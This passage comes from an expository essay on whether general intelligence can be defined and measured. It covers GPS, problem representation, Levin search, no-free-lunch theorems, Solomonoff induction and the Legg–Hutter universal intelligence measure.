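| 6 | medium | B | C | put the medium disc in place |
| 7 | small | A | C | put the small disc in place |

A textbook chapter, *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*, gives the same plan as three subgoals: move everything above the largest disc to the second peg, move the largest disc to the third, then move the other discs onto it. This works for any number of discs because moving the smaller pile is the same puzzle with one disc fewer. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves for $n$ discs, then $T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1$, which comes to $2^n - 1$. The written plan is just as short for twenty discs, although the puzzle then has about 3.5 billion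 states and the solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

### What GPS solved and what people had to supply

Means-ends analysis also applies to problems that don't involve discs. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate it with a person in Pittsburgh who needs to get to an office in California. The biggest difference between her situation and her goal is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that reduces it is a flight. She can't take one yet, so her next problems are getting to the airport and getting a ticket.

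Newell and Simon developed GPS on proofs in symbolic logic and compared its steps with transcripts of people thinking aloud while doing similar tasks. George Ernst then tried the program on other material. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) examined how to describe such varied tasks to one program. By 1969 they had eleven tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, parsing sentences, measuring out water with jugs, and the puzzle of walking across each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. Euler proved in the 1730s, by counting how many bridges touch each piece of land, that no such walk exists. GPS had operators for crossing bridges but none for counting them, so it could only keep searching for a route without finding one.

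In Peter Norvig's textbook on AI programming, the chapter *GPS* describes the original vision as a single program that could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem". That was a lot to be given. A programmer had to decide how to write down the states, list the operators, list the kinds of difference and rank them by importance. The ranking matters even with three discs. If the programmer ranked the small disc's position above the large disc's, GPS would put the small disc on C and then have to undo its most important achievement before it could move anything else there. Laird and Rosenbloom say that a key insight in solving any problem is knowing which operators and which aspects of the situation to include. GPS got this from the programmer. (Simon and Newell each came back to the question later, Simon with a program called UNDERSTAND and Newell with one called Soar.)

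Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, quotes Simon and Newell's 1958 prediction that machines would come to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The General Problem Solver (GPS) didn't reach that range. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, his 1986 postscript to his 1971 Turing Award lecture, John McCarthy argued that it fell short because problems in general don't take the form of turning one expression into another by fixed rules, and because most of the knowledge that solvers need is hard to write as such rules. He still credited GPS as the first system to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from any particular subject.

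Other researchers drew a broader lesson, that general methods are weak without knowledge, and Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) made it a principle in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They see a continuum between already knowing a solution and being able to search for it, and they argue that a solver with only general methods will not be able to narrow its searches enough. Many searches take a lot of work and storing the result takes little, so it is worth keeping what earlier searchers found. For example, most people know that lightning is electrical, but very few of them learned it by experiment.

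This is evidence against the capacity of the General Problem Solver (GPS) to solve problems with limited computation. It is little evidence about what GPS could do without that limit, because a general method might still succeed if it could run for long enough.

### The same problem in a better description

A better description can save more work than a faster search. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, Amarel studied how the formulation of a problem affects how efficiently a system can solve it. In his main example, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. If the description records each person's position, there are $2^7 = 128$ states, because the six people and the boat can each be on either bank. But it makes no difference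 which missionary or which cannibal is where, so it's enough to count how many of each are on the left bank. Each count can be from 0 to 3, and the boat can be on either bank, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states.

The saving is much larger in a puzzle that Newell and Simon gave to many people. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. If a state is just an assignment of digits to letters, there are nine letters left and nine digits to share among them, so there are 9! = 362,880 possible assignments. Laird and Rosenbloom point out that the puzzle gets easier if the states also include the carries between columns and whether each number is odd or even. In fact it then needs almost no search. Counting columns from the right:

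1. In column 1, 5 + 5 = 10, so T = 0 and there is a carry.
2. In column 2, L + L + 1 ends in R, so R is odd.
3. In column 5, O + E ends in O, so E plus any carry comes to 0 or 10. Since T is already 0, E = 9, with a carry coming in and another going out.
4. In column 6, 5 + G + 1 = R, so R is at least 7. It is odd and 9 is taken, so R = 7 and G = 1.
5. In column 3, A + A plus any carry ends in 9, so there is a carry. Therefore L = 8 rather than 3, and A = 4.
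6. In column 4, N + 7 ends in B and produces a carry, so N = B + 3. Only 2, 3 and 6 are left, so N = 6, B = 3 and O = 2.

The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

The best-known example of the effect is the mutilated chessboard. A chessboard has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover it exactly. If we cut off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? The obvious approach is to search through arrangements of dominoes. Roitblat mentions that the full board has over 12 million complete coverings, and on the cut board a searcher would have to try a great many partial arrangements, none of which can be completed.

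The colours of the squares also give the answer. Opposite corners of a chessboard are the same colour, so removing two of them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and no covering is possible. The same argument works for a board with a million squares, whereas someone who had searched all the arrangements on the small board would have to start again.

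Some solvers need the better description. Many theorem-proving programs rely on a single rule of inference called resolution. Mathematicians have proved that if such a program is given the puzzle as a plain list of squares and possible domino positions, the length of even the shortest proof grows exponentially with the side of the board. A better search method can't help, because no short proof exists using only that rule and that description.

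In McCarthy's example, a jar is sterile if it is sealed and all the bacteria in it are dead. A program that can represent only particular bacteria would have to deal with them one at a time, but one that can represent *all the bacteria in the jar* can work out that sealing and heating the jar will sterilize it. McCarthy adds that making a language more expressive always makes the programs that reason with it more complex, so a solver can't simply adopt the most expressive language available.

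Craig Kaplan and Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) studied how people find the better description, using four versions of the cut board. One was blank, one was coloured, one had the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and one had "bread" and "butter". People generally began by trying to lay dominoes. Those with the bread-and-butter board tended to find the solution soonest, and those with the blank board took longest, although the geometry was the same. People who succeeded had often noticed something that stayed the same in all their failed attempts, such as two squares of one colour being left over.

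Roitblat quotes their comparison with looking for a diamond in a huge, dark room, where after groping around for a while it may be better to look for the light switch. But looking for the switch is also a search, through possible descriptions of the problem instead of possible answers, and nobody has a complete list of those descriptions. The labels on the squares gave people a good part of the new description, so the study is better evidence about how people respond to hints than about how they manage without any.

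### Problems that nobody has structured

Many problems, unlike puzzles, don't come with rules. Simon discussed the difference in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). In Roitblat's summary, a well-structured problem has a definite test for solutions, a set of possible moves, and a problem space that includes the initial state, the goal and everything in between. An ill-structured problem lacks some or all of these.

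One of Simon's examples was an architect designing a house. The client has a site, some money and a few wishes. Nobody has a list of all possible houses or a test that picks out the right one, and the wishes may change once the client sees a drawing. The architect breaks the job into pieces, such as arranging the rooms on one floor, and each piece may be fairly well structured by the time he works on it. Simon thought that much of what we call problem solving goes into structuring problems in this way, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. He also thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague. Even in chess, which looks well structured, a player who can't search the whole game has to keep setting herself smaller problems that the rules don't mention.

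Roitblat gives larger examples, such as whether the trouble with Venice is best described as the sea getting into the lagoon, the city being too low, or too much carbon in the atmosphere. Each description implies different operators and a different idea of success. He points out that ordinary people face smaller problems of the same sort every day. A woman whose father can no longer live alone has to decide whether the problem is his stairs, his loneliness or her job before she can look for a solution. This sort of modelling seems to be a large part of an ordinary adult's competence, and a test of well-posed puzzles would not measure it.

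Roitblat argues that current AI models can't be generally intelligent, because people model the problem for them. People choose the training data, the network's design, the measure of success and the prompt, and the machine only adjusts its parameters.

Most of that list is irrelevant, because designing a solver is different from describing a particular problem to it. People don't design their own brains either, and most learned numerals and algebra from a teacher. Only the part of the objection about describing individual problems would count against generality, and researchers can test it by giving a system a situation that nobody has already framed for it.

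### Levin's universal search

Suppose someone has modelled a problem, and a program can check any proposed answer. Is there one method that will find an answer to every such problem that has one?

McCarthy describes an early experiment in which Richard Friedberg represented behaviour by computer programs, a completely general method, and had a machine improve the programs by changing them at random and testing them. The machine only learned to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy's explanation was that a small change in behaviour usually doesn't correspond to a small change in the text of a program. Simon showed that testing each program thoroughly and scrapping any that wasn't perfect would have worked better.

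In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search through whole programs that comes with a guarantee. Every program is a string of bits. Levin's search runs all of them in parallel, and gives a program of $L$ bits a fraction $2^{-L}$ of the running time. A ten-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. (The fractions add up to no more than one if no program is the opening part of another, which is easy to arrange.) Whenever a program prints something, the search checks it, and it stops at the first correct answer. Suppose some program of $L$ bits prints a correct answer in $t$ steps, including the time for the check. It will have had its $t$ steps by the time the whole search has run for about

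$$\frac{t}{2^{-L}} = 2^L \times t$$

steps.

Since there are infinitely many programs, a real computer would have to work in rounds. In round $k$ it runs each program of up to $k$ bits from the beginning for $2^{k-L}$ steps, so the round takes at most $2^k$ steps. The successful program finishes in the first round where $2^{k-L}$ is at least $t$. All the rounds up to and including that one take less than four times $2^L \times t$ steps in total.

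Here is what that means for a program that needs only 1,000 steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second:

| Length of the program, $L$ | Steps, $2^L \times 1{,}000$ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about $10^9$ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about $10^{15}$ | 13 days |
| 60 bits | about $10^{21}$ | 36,000 years |
| 200 bits | about $10^{63}$ | over $10^{36}$ times the age of the universe |

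Two hundred bits is 25 characters of ordinary text, and few useful programs are that short.

The factor $2^L$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, though. If the best program for factoring whole numbers is $L$ bits long, Levin's search takes roughly $2^L$ times as long as that program to factor any number, even though nobody knows which program it is. Theorists often ignore constant factors, and in that sense Levin's search is an optimal method for every problem with checkable answers.

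The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much knowledge shortens the search. Suppose that 180 of the 200 bits are a routine that the solver has already learned and can call by a ten-bit name. The program is then 30 bits long, and the search takes about $10^{12}$ steps instead of $10^{63}$. At the same speed, it finishes in about eighteen minutes. Lenat and Feigenbaum's stored results can shorten a search this much, and so can a good representation.

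Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) replaced the large multiplying factor with an additive constant. The method starts from any program that defines the problem, however slow. It spends part of its time looking for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a certain time, and part of its time running the fastest program it has found. On large inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the best provable time bound, plus some usually smaller terms and a constant. The constant is the same for all inputs, but it grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 2,000 bits, or 250 characters, it would be roughly $2^{2000}$, or about $10^{602}$, steps.

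### Hashes, and questions without a test

Some problems have answers that are easy to check and that no physical solver could find. A hash function turns a string of any length into a string of fixed length, and if it is secure, the only way to get from the output back to an input is, in effect, to try inputs. Suppose someone writes down 4,096 random bits, computes a 4,096-bit hash of them and publishes the hash. Anyone can check a guess in a moment, but finding a correct one would take something like $2^{4096}$ guesses, or $10^{1233}$. A quantum computer using the best known general search would need about the square root of that, which is still $10^{616}$. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed no more than about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang. (Nobody has proved that any hash function is secure in this sense, but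 cryptographers have tried very hard to break the good ones.)

Levin's search has open-budget capacity for this problem because it would find the answer in some finite number of steps. But the short program that tries every string takes far too long, and the quick program that prints the secret is about as long as the secret. The person who wrote down the bits can answer by looking at her piece of paper. She can do this because she has 512 bytes of data that other people lack, not because she is more intelligent.

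A Levin search also never stops if there is nothing to find, as with a covering of the mutilated chessboard. A Levin search for a formal proof that no covering exists would eventually succeed, because a program can check a formal proof. Running both searches would answer the question, but someone has to think of looking for the proof. The halting problem shows that for some classes of question, even the two searches together won't always finish.

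Other questions have no mechanical test. No program can check whether a house plan is right for a client, or which explanation of the fall of Rome is best. Roitblat notes that with a problem like climate change, there may be no way to tell for certain whether a solution worked, even after people have tried it. Sometimes a question that does have a test can replace the original, such as which house costs least per square metre, but this may not be what the client wanted to know.

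### What "enough time" leaves out

Levin's search, published in 1973, would fit on a page or two of code. If a system is generally intelligent whenever it could solve every problem in some wide class given enough time and memory, then this program qualifies, at least for problems whose answers can be checked. Yet it contains no knowledge of any subject, and it would need far longer than the age of the universe to find most programs of 25 characters. Anyone who thinks people have something it lacks will probably point to how quickly they learn or how much searching they avoid, both of which concern the time and computation needed to solve a problem.

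This is a problem for Hassabis's phrase "given enough time and memory (and data)". He presumably thinks that brains are practical as well as general, but then "enough" has to mean some particular amount. Deutsch can give a better reply, that Levin's search doesn't explain anything and that it needs a mechanical test, which nobody has for good explanations. That would keep the program from counting as a universal explainer, though he would still need his premise that explaining is all-or-nothing.

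Requiring a system to solve every checkable problem on one realistic budget is no better, since nobody could invert hashes on that budget. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, similarly notes that an agent with limited resources has to favour some problems over others. This seems to imply that no such agent could be generally intelligent, yet there is a century of evidence for something like general intelligence in people. He therefore asks whether an agent can solve a wide range of tasks *up to a given difficulty*, where difficulty may depend on the resources that a solution takes.

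For Levin's search, a natural measure of difficulty is $L + \log_2 t$, the number of times the budget has to double, starting from a single step. With $10^{15}$ steps, the search can solve any checkable problem with a difficulty of up to about 48. People would have no such sharp cut-off on this scale. A program for multiplying ten-digit numbers is short and fast, while a program for recognising a friend's face is, as far as anyone knows, very long. Recognising the face therefore scores as much harder, although nearly everyone can do it and hardly anyone can do the multiplication in their head.

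## Averaging performance over every possible problem

To say how wide a range of tasks an agent can solve, someone has to combine its results on different tasks. The obvious way is to score it on every problem in a class $C$, decide how much each problem should count, and add up:

$$\sum_{p \in C} w(p)\, s(p)$$

Here $s(p)$ is the score on problem $p$, from 0 to 1, and $w(p)$ is the weight of that problem. Two well-known results about learning come from this sum with different weights. If every problem has the same weight, all learners get the same total. If simpler problems have more weight, some learners do better than others, but which ones depends on how simplicity is defined.

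### Sixteen functions and one unseen label

The results for equal weights are called no-free-lunch theorems. Cullen Schaffer (1994) and David Wolpert (1996) proved them for learning from examples, and Wolpert and William Macready (1997) proved them for optimisation. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the version for learning: over all yes-or-no classification problems, every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it hasn't seen.

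The smallest interesting case has inputs of two bits, so there are four of them. A Boolean function gives each input the label 0 or 1, which makes $2^4 = 16$ functions. A learner sees the labels of 00, 01 and 10, and has to guess the label of 11. Suppose the labels it sees are 0, 1 and 1. Two functions fit:

| Input | OR (at least one bit is 1) | XOR (exactly one bit is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
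| 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

OR and XOR differ only on the input 11, where OR gives 1 and XOR gives 0, so a learner that has seen only the other three labels will be right about one function and wrong about the other, whatever it guesses. Those three labels can come out in eight ways, and each leaves two functions that disagree about 11. The learner is right about one function in each pair, or 8 of the 16. Tossing a coin also averages a half, and so does deliberately choosing the answer that looks less likely.

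The same counting proof works for larger problems, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives it for $n$ inputs and $k$ possible labels. After a learner has seen $m$ labels, $k^{n-m}$ functions still fit, and exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them assign a given label to a given unseen input. The learner's prediction for that input is therefore correct for one in every $k$ of the remaining functions.

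Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem is about searching for the highest value of a function. Every search method that never tries the same point twice finds high values equally fast when averaged over all possible functions. On this average, a method that walks uphill does no better than one that walks downhill. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem, and according to The Decoder, the no-free-lunch limit is why Hassabis conceded that finite systems have to specialise.

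Learning from earlier problems doesn't help if all sequences of problems count equally. Suppose someone has met ten of these two-bit functions, and every one was OR. If all sequences of eleven functions count equally, each of the sixteen functions is still equally likely to come next, even though she will probably expect OR again. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to evolution by imagining a population of creatures, each wired to compute one function, and a daily test that kills every creature with the wrong answer. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. So neither experience nor evolution can produce a useful bias unless there was some bias at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think chemistry supplied one, because molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones.

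### LeCun's count of visual functions

LeCun has his own argument with equal weights. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he backs up his view of human intelligence with a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If we treat each fibre as either on or off, the visual cortex receives a million bits at a time, and recognising a pattern means answering yes or no for every possible combination of those bits. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, or about $10^{301{,}030}$, so the number of Boolean functions on them is

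$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}.$$

If a brain has $10^{14}$ synapses and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, a complete description of the brain takes $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits. Its synapses can therefore specify at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ different functions. Written as a decimal, their share of all the functions has roughly $3 \times 10^{301{,}029}$ zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise objected that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions.

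The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to anything else made of matter. A computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe could specify at most $2^{10^{80}}$ functions. Written as a decimal, its share of the possible functions would still begin with about $3 \times 10^{301{,}029}$ zeros.

The count also doesn't distinguish a person from a chess program, because it gives an upper limit that depends only on storage. A chess program with $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits (400 terabytes) of stored positions would have the same limit as a person, although it could only play chess.

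Nearly all of the missing functions also have no pattern, so the only way to ask for one is to list its $10^{301{,}030}$ labels, which nobody could do. Nor do these functions refute Hassabis's claim, because he allowed the memory to grow. Each function is a finite table, and a universal machine could look up the answers if the table were written on a long enough tape. LeCun has shown that every finite system is specialised relative to a class of problems that are almost all noise.

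### Why equal weights are a strong assumption

Giving every possible problem equal weight amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future, so it is not a neutral choice. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, use the colour of the sky as their example. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, and every possible history of sky colours counts equally, it is just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. Nobody could learn anything under this assumption, which is why all learners are equally bad.

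Goldblum and colleagues point out that when every possible problem has equal weight, a problem chosen at random will almost certainly have labels without any pattern. This is because almost every long string of bits is incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string will print it. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-19}$ programs of at most $n-20$ bits, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

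They then use this fact to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If a small classifier predicts labels better than chance, the labels can be compressed by storing the classifier and a short list of corrections instead. Random labels can't be compressed this way, so no classifier that is small compared with the data will do noticeably better than chance on them. Conversely, if a trained network does compress the labels of a real dataset, that dataset is not typical of the ones in the theorem.

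Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on such things as clicks on adverts and airline delays, and rearranged each row into a small picture, although the data had no spatial structure. Networks designed for computer vision still compressed the labels of most of the tables well enough to give provable limits on the networks' errors. In another experiment, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned much higher probabilities to sequences of numbers that short formulas can produce. Even untrained GPT models with random weights showed some of this bias.

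People chose to collect these datasets, probably in the hope that the labels were predictable, so the datasets are poor evidence that most of nature is simple. But the experiments are good evidence that each subject doesn't need its own specially designed learner, at least for the kinds of problem people bring to a computer. People often take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that it does.

### Solomonoff induction

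If equal weights are wrong, some problems or hypotheses have to count for more than others. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will say that 10 comes next. But *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a formula, $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, whose first four terms are also 2, 4, 6 and 8 but whose fifth is 58. We prefer 10 because its rule is simpler.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simple explanations into a general method of prediction. The method considers every program that could have printed the data so far, and gives a program of $L$ bits a weight of $2^{-L}$. The predicted probability of each possible next symbol is proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it next. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the method's two parts to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations,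 and to William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

If some program of $L$ bits prints the true sequence of bits, the method makes at most $L$ mistakes in predicting it, however long the sequence gets. That program alone contributes at least $2^{-L}$ to the probability that the method gives the sequence, whatever its length. Each time the method predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of no more than a half, so the probability of the whole sequence falls to half or less of what it was. More than $L$ mistakes would therefore bring that probability below $2^{-L}$, which is impossible.

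For a program of 200 bits, that is 200 mistakes. Levin's search could never reach a program of that length in practice, but Solomonoff's guarantee limits only the number of mistakes, not the amount of computation. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because some programs run for a very long time before printing the next symbol, others never print it, and by the halting theorem no general procedure can tell which are which.

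There is a free lunch with weights like Solomonoff's, though Lattimore and Hutter could prove only a small one. They consider a learner that sees all but a few of the labels in a very large problem and, if every label it has seen is 1, guesses 1 for the rest. The function that always gives 1 has such a short description that its weight doesn't dwindle as the problem grows, so the learner beats chance on average. They call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show by how much.

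Nor is a preference for simplicity enough by itself. Lattimore and Hutter describe sixteen inputs, from 0000 to 1111, whose true label is just their first bit. A learner that always chooses the simplest function consistent with its data sees the first eight, all labelled 0. The simplest function is that everything is 0, and the learner gets every one of the other eight wrong. If someone had picked the training examples by tossing coins, it would very probably have found the rule. (With inputs this short, "simplest" depends a good deal on the choice of language, as Lattimore and Hutter admit.)

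### Belot's theorems, which need no weights

Everything so far depends on how we weight the problems, so a defender of universal learners can always reply that the weights were wrong. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) collects results that don't use weights. In the simplest, a learner is shown an infinite sequence of bits one at a time and tries to guess each bit before seeing it. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right.

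After a learner's last mistake, all its guesses are correct, so the finite opening up to that point determines the rest of the sequence. There are only as many finite openings as whole numbers, so a learner can learn only a countable infinity of sequences. Georg Cantor proved that the set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, which is a larger infinity, so every learner fails on far more sequences than it learns. Every learner also has an "evil twin" that always guesses the opposite and succeeds only where the first one fails.

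Most of those sequences are patternless, so the reply to equal weights works here too. Belot's results for computable learners and computable sequences are harder to dismiss. He quotes the basic argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any learning machine, we can build a sequence by running the machine and writing down the opposite of its prediction at each step. The sequence follows a definite rule, since a program produced it, yet the machine gets every bit wrong.

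Another machine could learn that sequence and everything the first machine learns. It would start by predicting the awkward sequence and, if the data ever departed from it, switch to imitating the first machine. But the same construction also works on the new machine, so for every learning machine there is a better one.

Putnam's argument is a more serious problem than LeCun's count for Hassabis's claim that a general system could learn anything computable. If learning a sequence means eventually predicting it correctly, then for every computable learner there is a computable sequence it will never learn, however much computation it is given. Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, but only because it is incomputable.

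Hassabis could answer that he meant an architecture, which can hold any learner, rather than one particular learner, or that a teacher might supply the rule. Both answers are fair, but they bring back Deutsch's point that somebody has to create the knowledge that goes into a universal computer. It's also unclear how often anyone would meet an unlearnable sequence by accident. Constructing one for a particular person would require something like a working simulation of her.

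### Legg and Hutter's measure

Predicting a sequence is only part of what we expect of an intelligent agent, which also has to act. Legg and Hutter proposed a measure for agents in general, from their informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | The agent: a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far |
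| $\mu$ | An environment: a computable rule for the chances of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far |
| $E$ | The set of all such environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| $V(\pi,\mu)$ | The total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ |
| $K(\mu)$ | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ on a chosen universal machine, the *reference machine* |
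| $\Upsilon(\pi)$ | The universal intelligence of the agent |

Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. Legg and Hutter instead halve the weight for every extra bit in the environment's description. The weight therefore depends on how complex the environment is, not how difficult. For example, a very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

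One of Legg and Hutter's simple environments has two actions, up and down. In round $k$ the agent gets a reward of $2^{-k}$ if its action differs from its last one, and otherwise nothing, so the best policy is to alternate. A learner can find this policy if it tracks its own recent actions, but not if it only keeps statistics on which action pays best. Legg and Hutter expect the learner that tracks its actions to score higher overall, because it can use every regularity the other can and some more. They also expect IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score below both. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in many simple environments.

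The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described some years earlier. It starts with Solomonoff's weights over all computable environments, updates them as it observes, and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Having the highest overall score doesn't make it good at any particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with a lot of knowledge about roads that AIXI would have to learn by trial and error.

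Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would rank on their measure. They expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might score as high or higher. This uncertainty is odd for a measure of general intelligence, because people are the standard example of it.

An adult's everyday competence may barely affect the score. Suppose an agent has two hundred household chores to do, and each is an environment whose shortest description takes at least 1,000 bits. Each chore then has a weight of no more than $2^{-1000}$, so an agent that failed at all two hundred would lose less than $10^{-298}$ from its score. A tiny improvement at the game of up and down would make up the loss.

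### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so $K(\mu)$ depends on which universal machine we choose. In a toy case with only three environments, the first takes 1 bit to describe on machine A, the second 2 and the third 3. On machine B, the first takes 3 bits, the second 2 and the third 1. A specialist agent gets the full reward in the first environment, which might be chess, and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half the reward in all three.

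| | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Environment 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Environment 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Υ on machine A** | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| **Υ on machine B** | | | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

The specialist is more intelligent than the generalist on machine A, but the generalist is much more intelligent on machine B, even though neither agent has changed.

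The choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's formula, though they thought it would matter little. Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any description. An extra two hundred bits matters little for a string that needs a million, and Solomonoff's guarantee still holds with at most two hundred extra mistakes. But Legg and Hutter's formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description, so two hundred extra bits can divide the weight by $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$.

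Acting makes the problem much worse. A predictor sees the right answer whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent sees only the consequences of what it does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this to construct a "dogmatic prior". Suppose that AIXI lives in a maze, and that its reference machine gives a huge weight to the hypothesis that turning right, even once, means no reward ever again. As long as AIXI keeps turning left, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so no observation counts against it. If AIXI begins 99% sure of it, it stays 99% sure. It then expects at most 1% of the maximum possible reward from turning right, so it will keep turning left as long as it expects more from that, and never find out that the right-hand corridor was safe.

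Leike and Hutter show that the dogma can make AIXI follow any computable policy almost perfectly, even one as stupid as "always turn left". By changing the machine used to measure universal intelligence, we can also bring AIXI's score as close as we like to the minimum, or any computable policy's score as close as we like to the maximum. They therefore call the measure "entirely subjective". Hutter had earlier proved, as a point in AIXI's favour, that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, including one that always turns left.

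Nobody has found a definition of a natural universal machine, so a defender who dismisses these reference machines as contrived is rejecting them because they give silly rankings, and must already have a ranking in mind. Leike and Hutter do agree that one of the machines, which has no short programs at all, is contrived.

The measure is also incomputable. To find the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, which the halting theorem makes impossible in general. Legg and Hutter accept this. They offer a definition rather than a test, and compare it with the definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of tests can capture either. That is a reasonable defence against the objection that the measure is impractical, which other critics have developed further, but it doesn't help with the choice of machine. Even if we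 knew the value of $K$ for every environment on every machine, we would still have to decide which machine to use.

### Simple from where?

Ebtekar and colleagues, again including Hutter, have a new answer to the problem of the reference machine. They concede that "simplicity" can stand for any preference, because any set of weights gives short descriptions in some language. They start from an "information vantage point", which is everything a learner already has access to, instead of looking for a neutral language. A hypothesis then counts as accessible if a short program can produce it with the help of that information. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who has memorised the play or knows where to find a copy.

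Ebtekar and colleagues prove that Solomonoff induction from such a vantage point is hard to beat. Apart from a small constant, another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. A program that contained next year's football results would predict them better, but no one can write that program now. Ebtekar and colleagues also mention several philosophers who doubt that Solomonoff induction deserves its status as the ideal for all learning.

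This seems to me an improvement as advice to a learner, who can only start from what she has, but it doesn't give us a single scale of generality. From the vantage point of an ordinary adult with a language, a kitchen and forty years of experience, cooking and calming a child have short descriptions, so she will score well. From the vantage point of a computer that holds only chess games, most of the short descriptions will be of chess. Choosing a vantage point therefore favors some tasks over others, just as writing a list of everyday tasks does, and the complaint about circularity applies to both.

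In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Joseph Chen argues that we should ask whether a definition of intelligence is more satisfactory than its rivals, and that it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. He takes four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a definition should be close to what people already mean by the word, exact, fruitful for science, and simple. Chen applies these tests to six definitions, including one that treats intelligence as maximising reward, and finds existing definitions too centred on humans or unsuitable for comparing people with machines.

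By these tests, Legg and Hutter's formula is exact once someone has chosen the machine. It has also produced many theorems, but Chen counts testability as part of being fruitful, and nobody can calculate the score of any person or program. The formula is also not obviously close to the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" if failing at every household chore makes no difference to the score.

Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. This is easier to test, since researchers can give people and machines the same things to predict. But Chen would still need to decide how much weight to give each possible future before saying which of two predictors is better overall. Belot's results show that every predictor fails on far more sequences than it learns, and that for any two different predictors, there are futures in which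 each does better than the other.

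## What an average adult can do

Researchers find out what adults can do now by writing a list of tasks and counting how many people succeed at each. Nobody has scored a real person with the formulas that average over every possible problem.

### The OECD's test of problem solving

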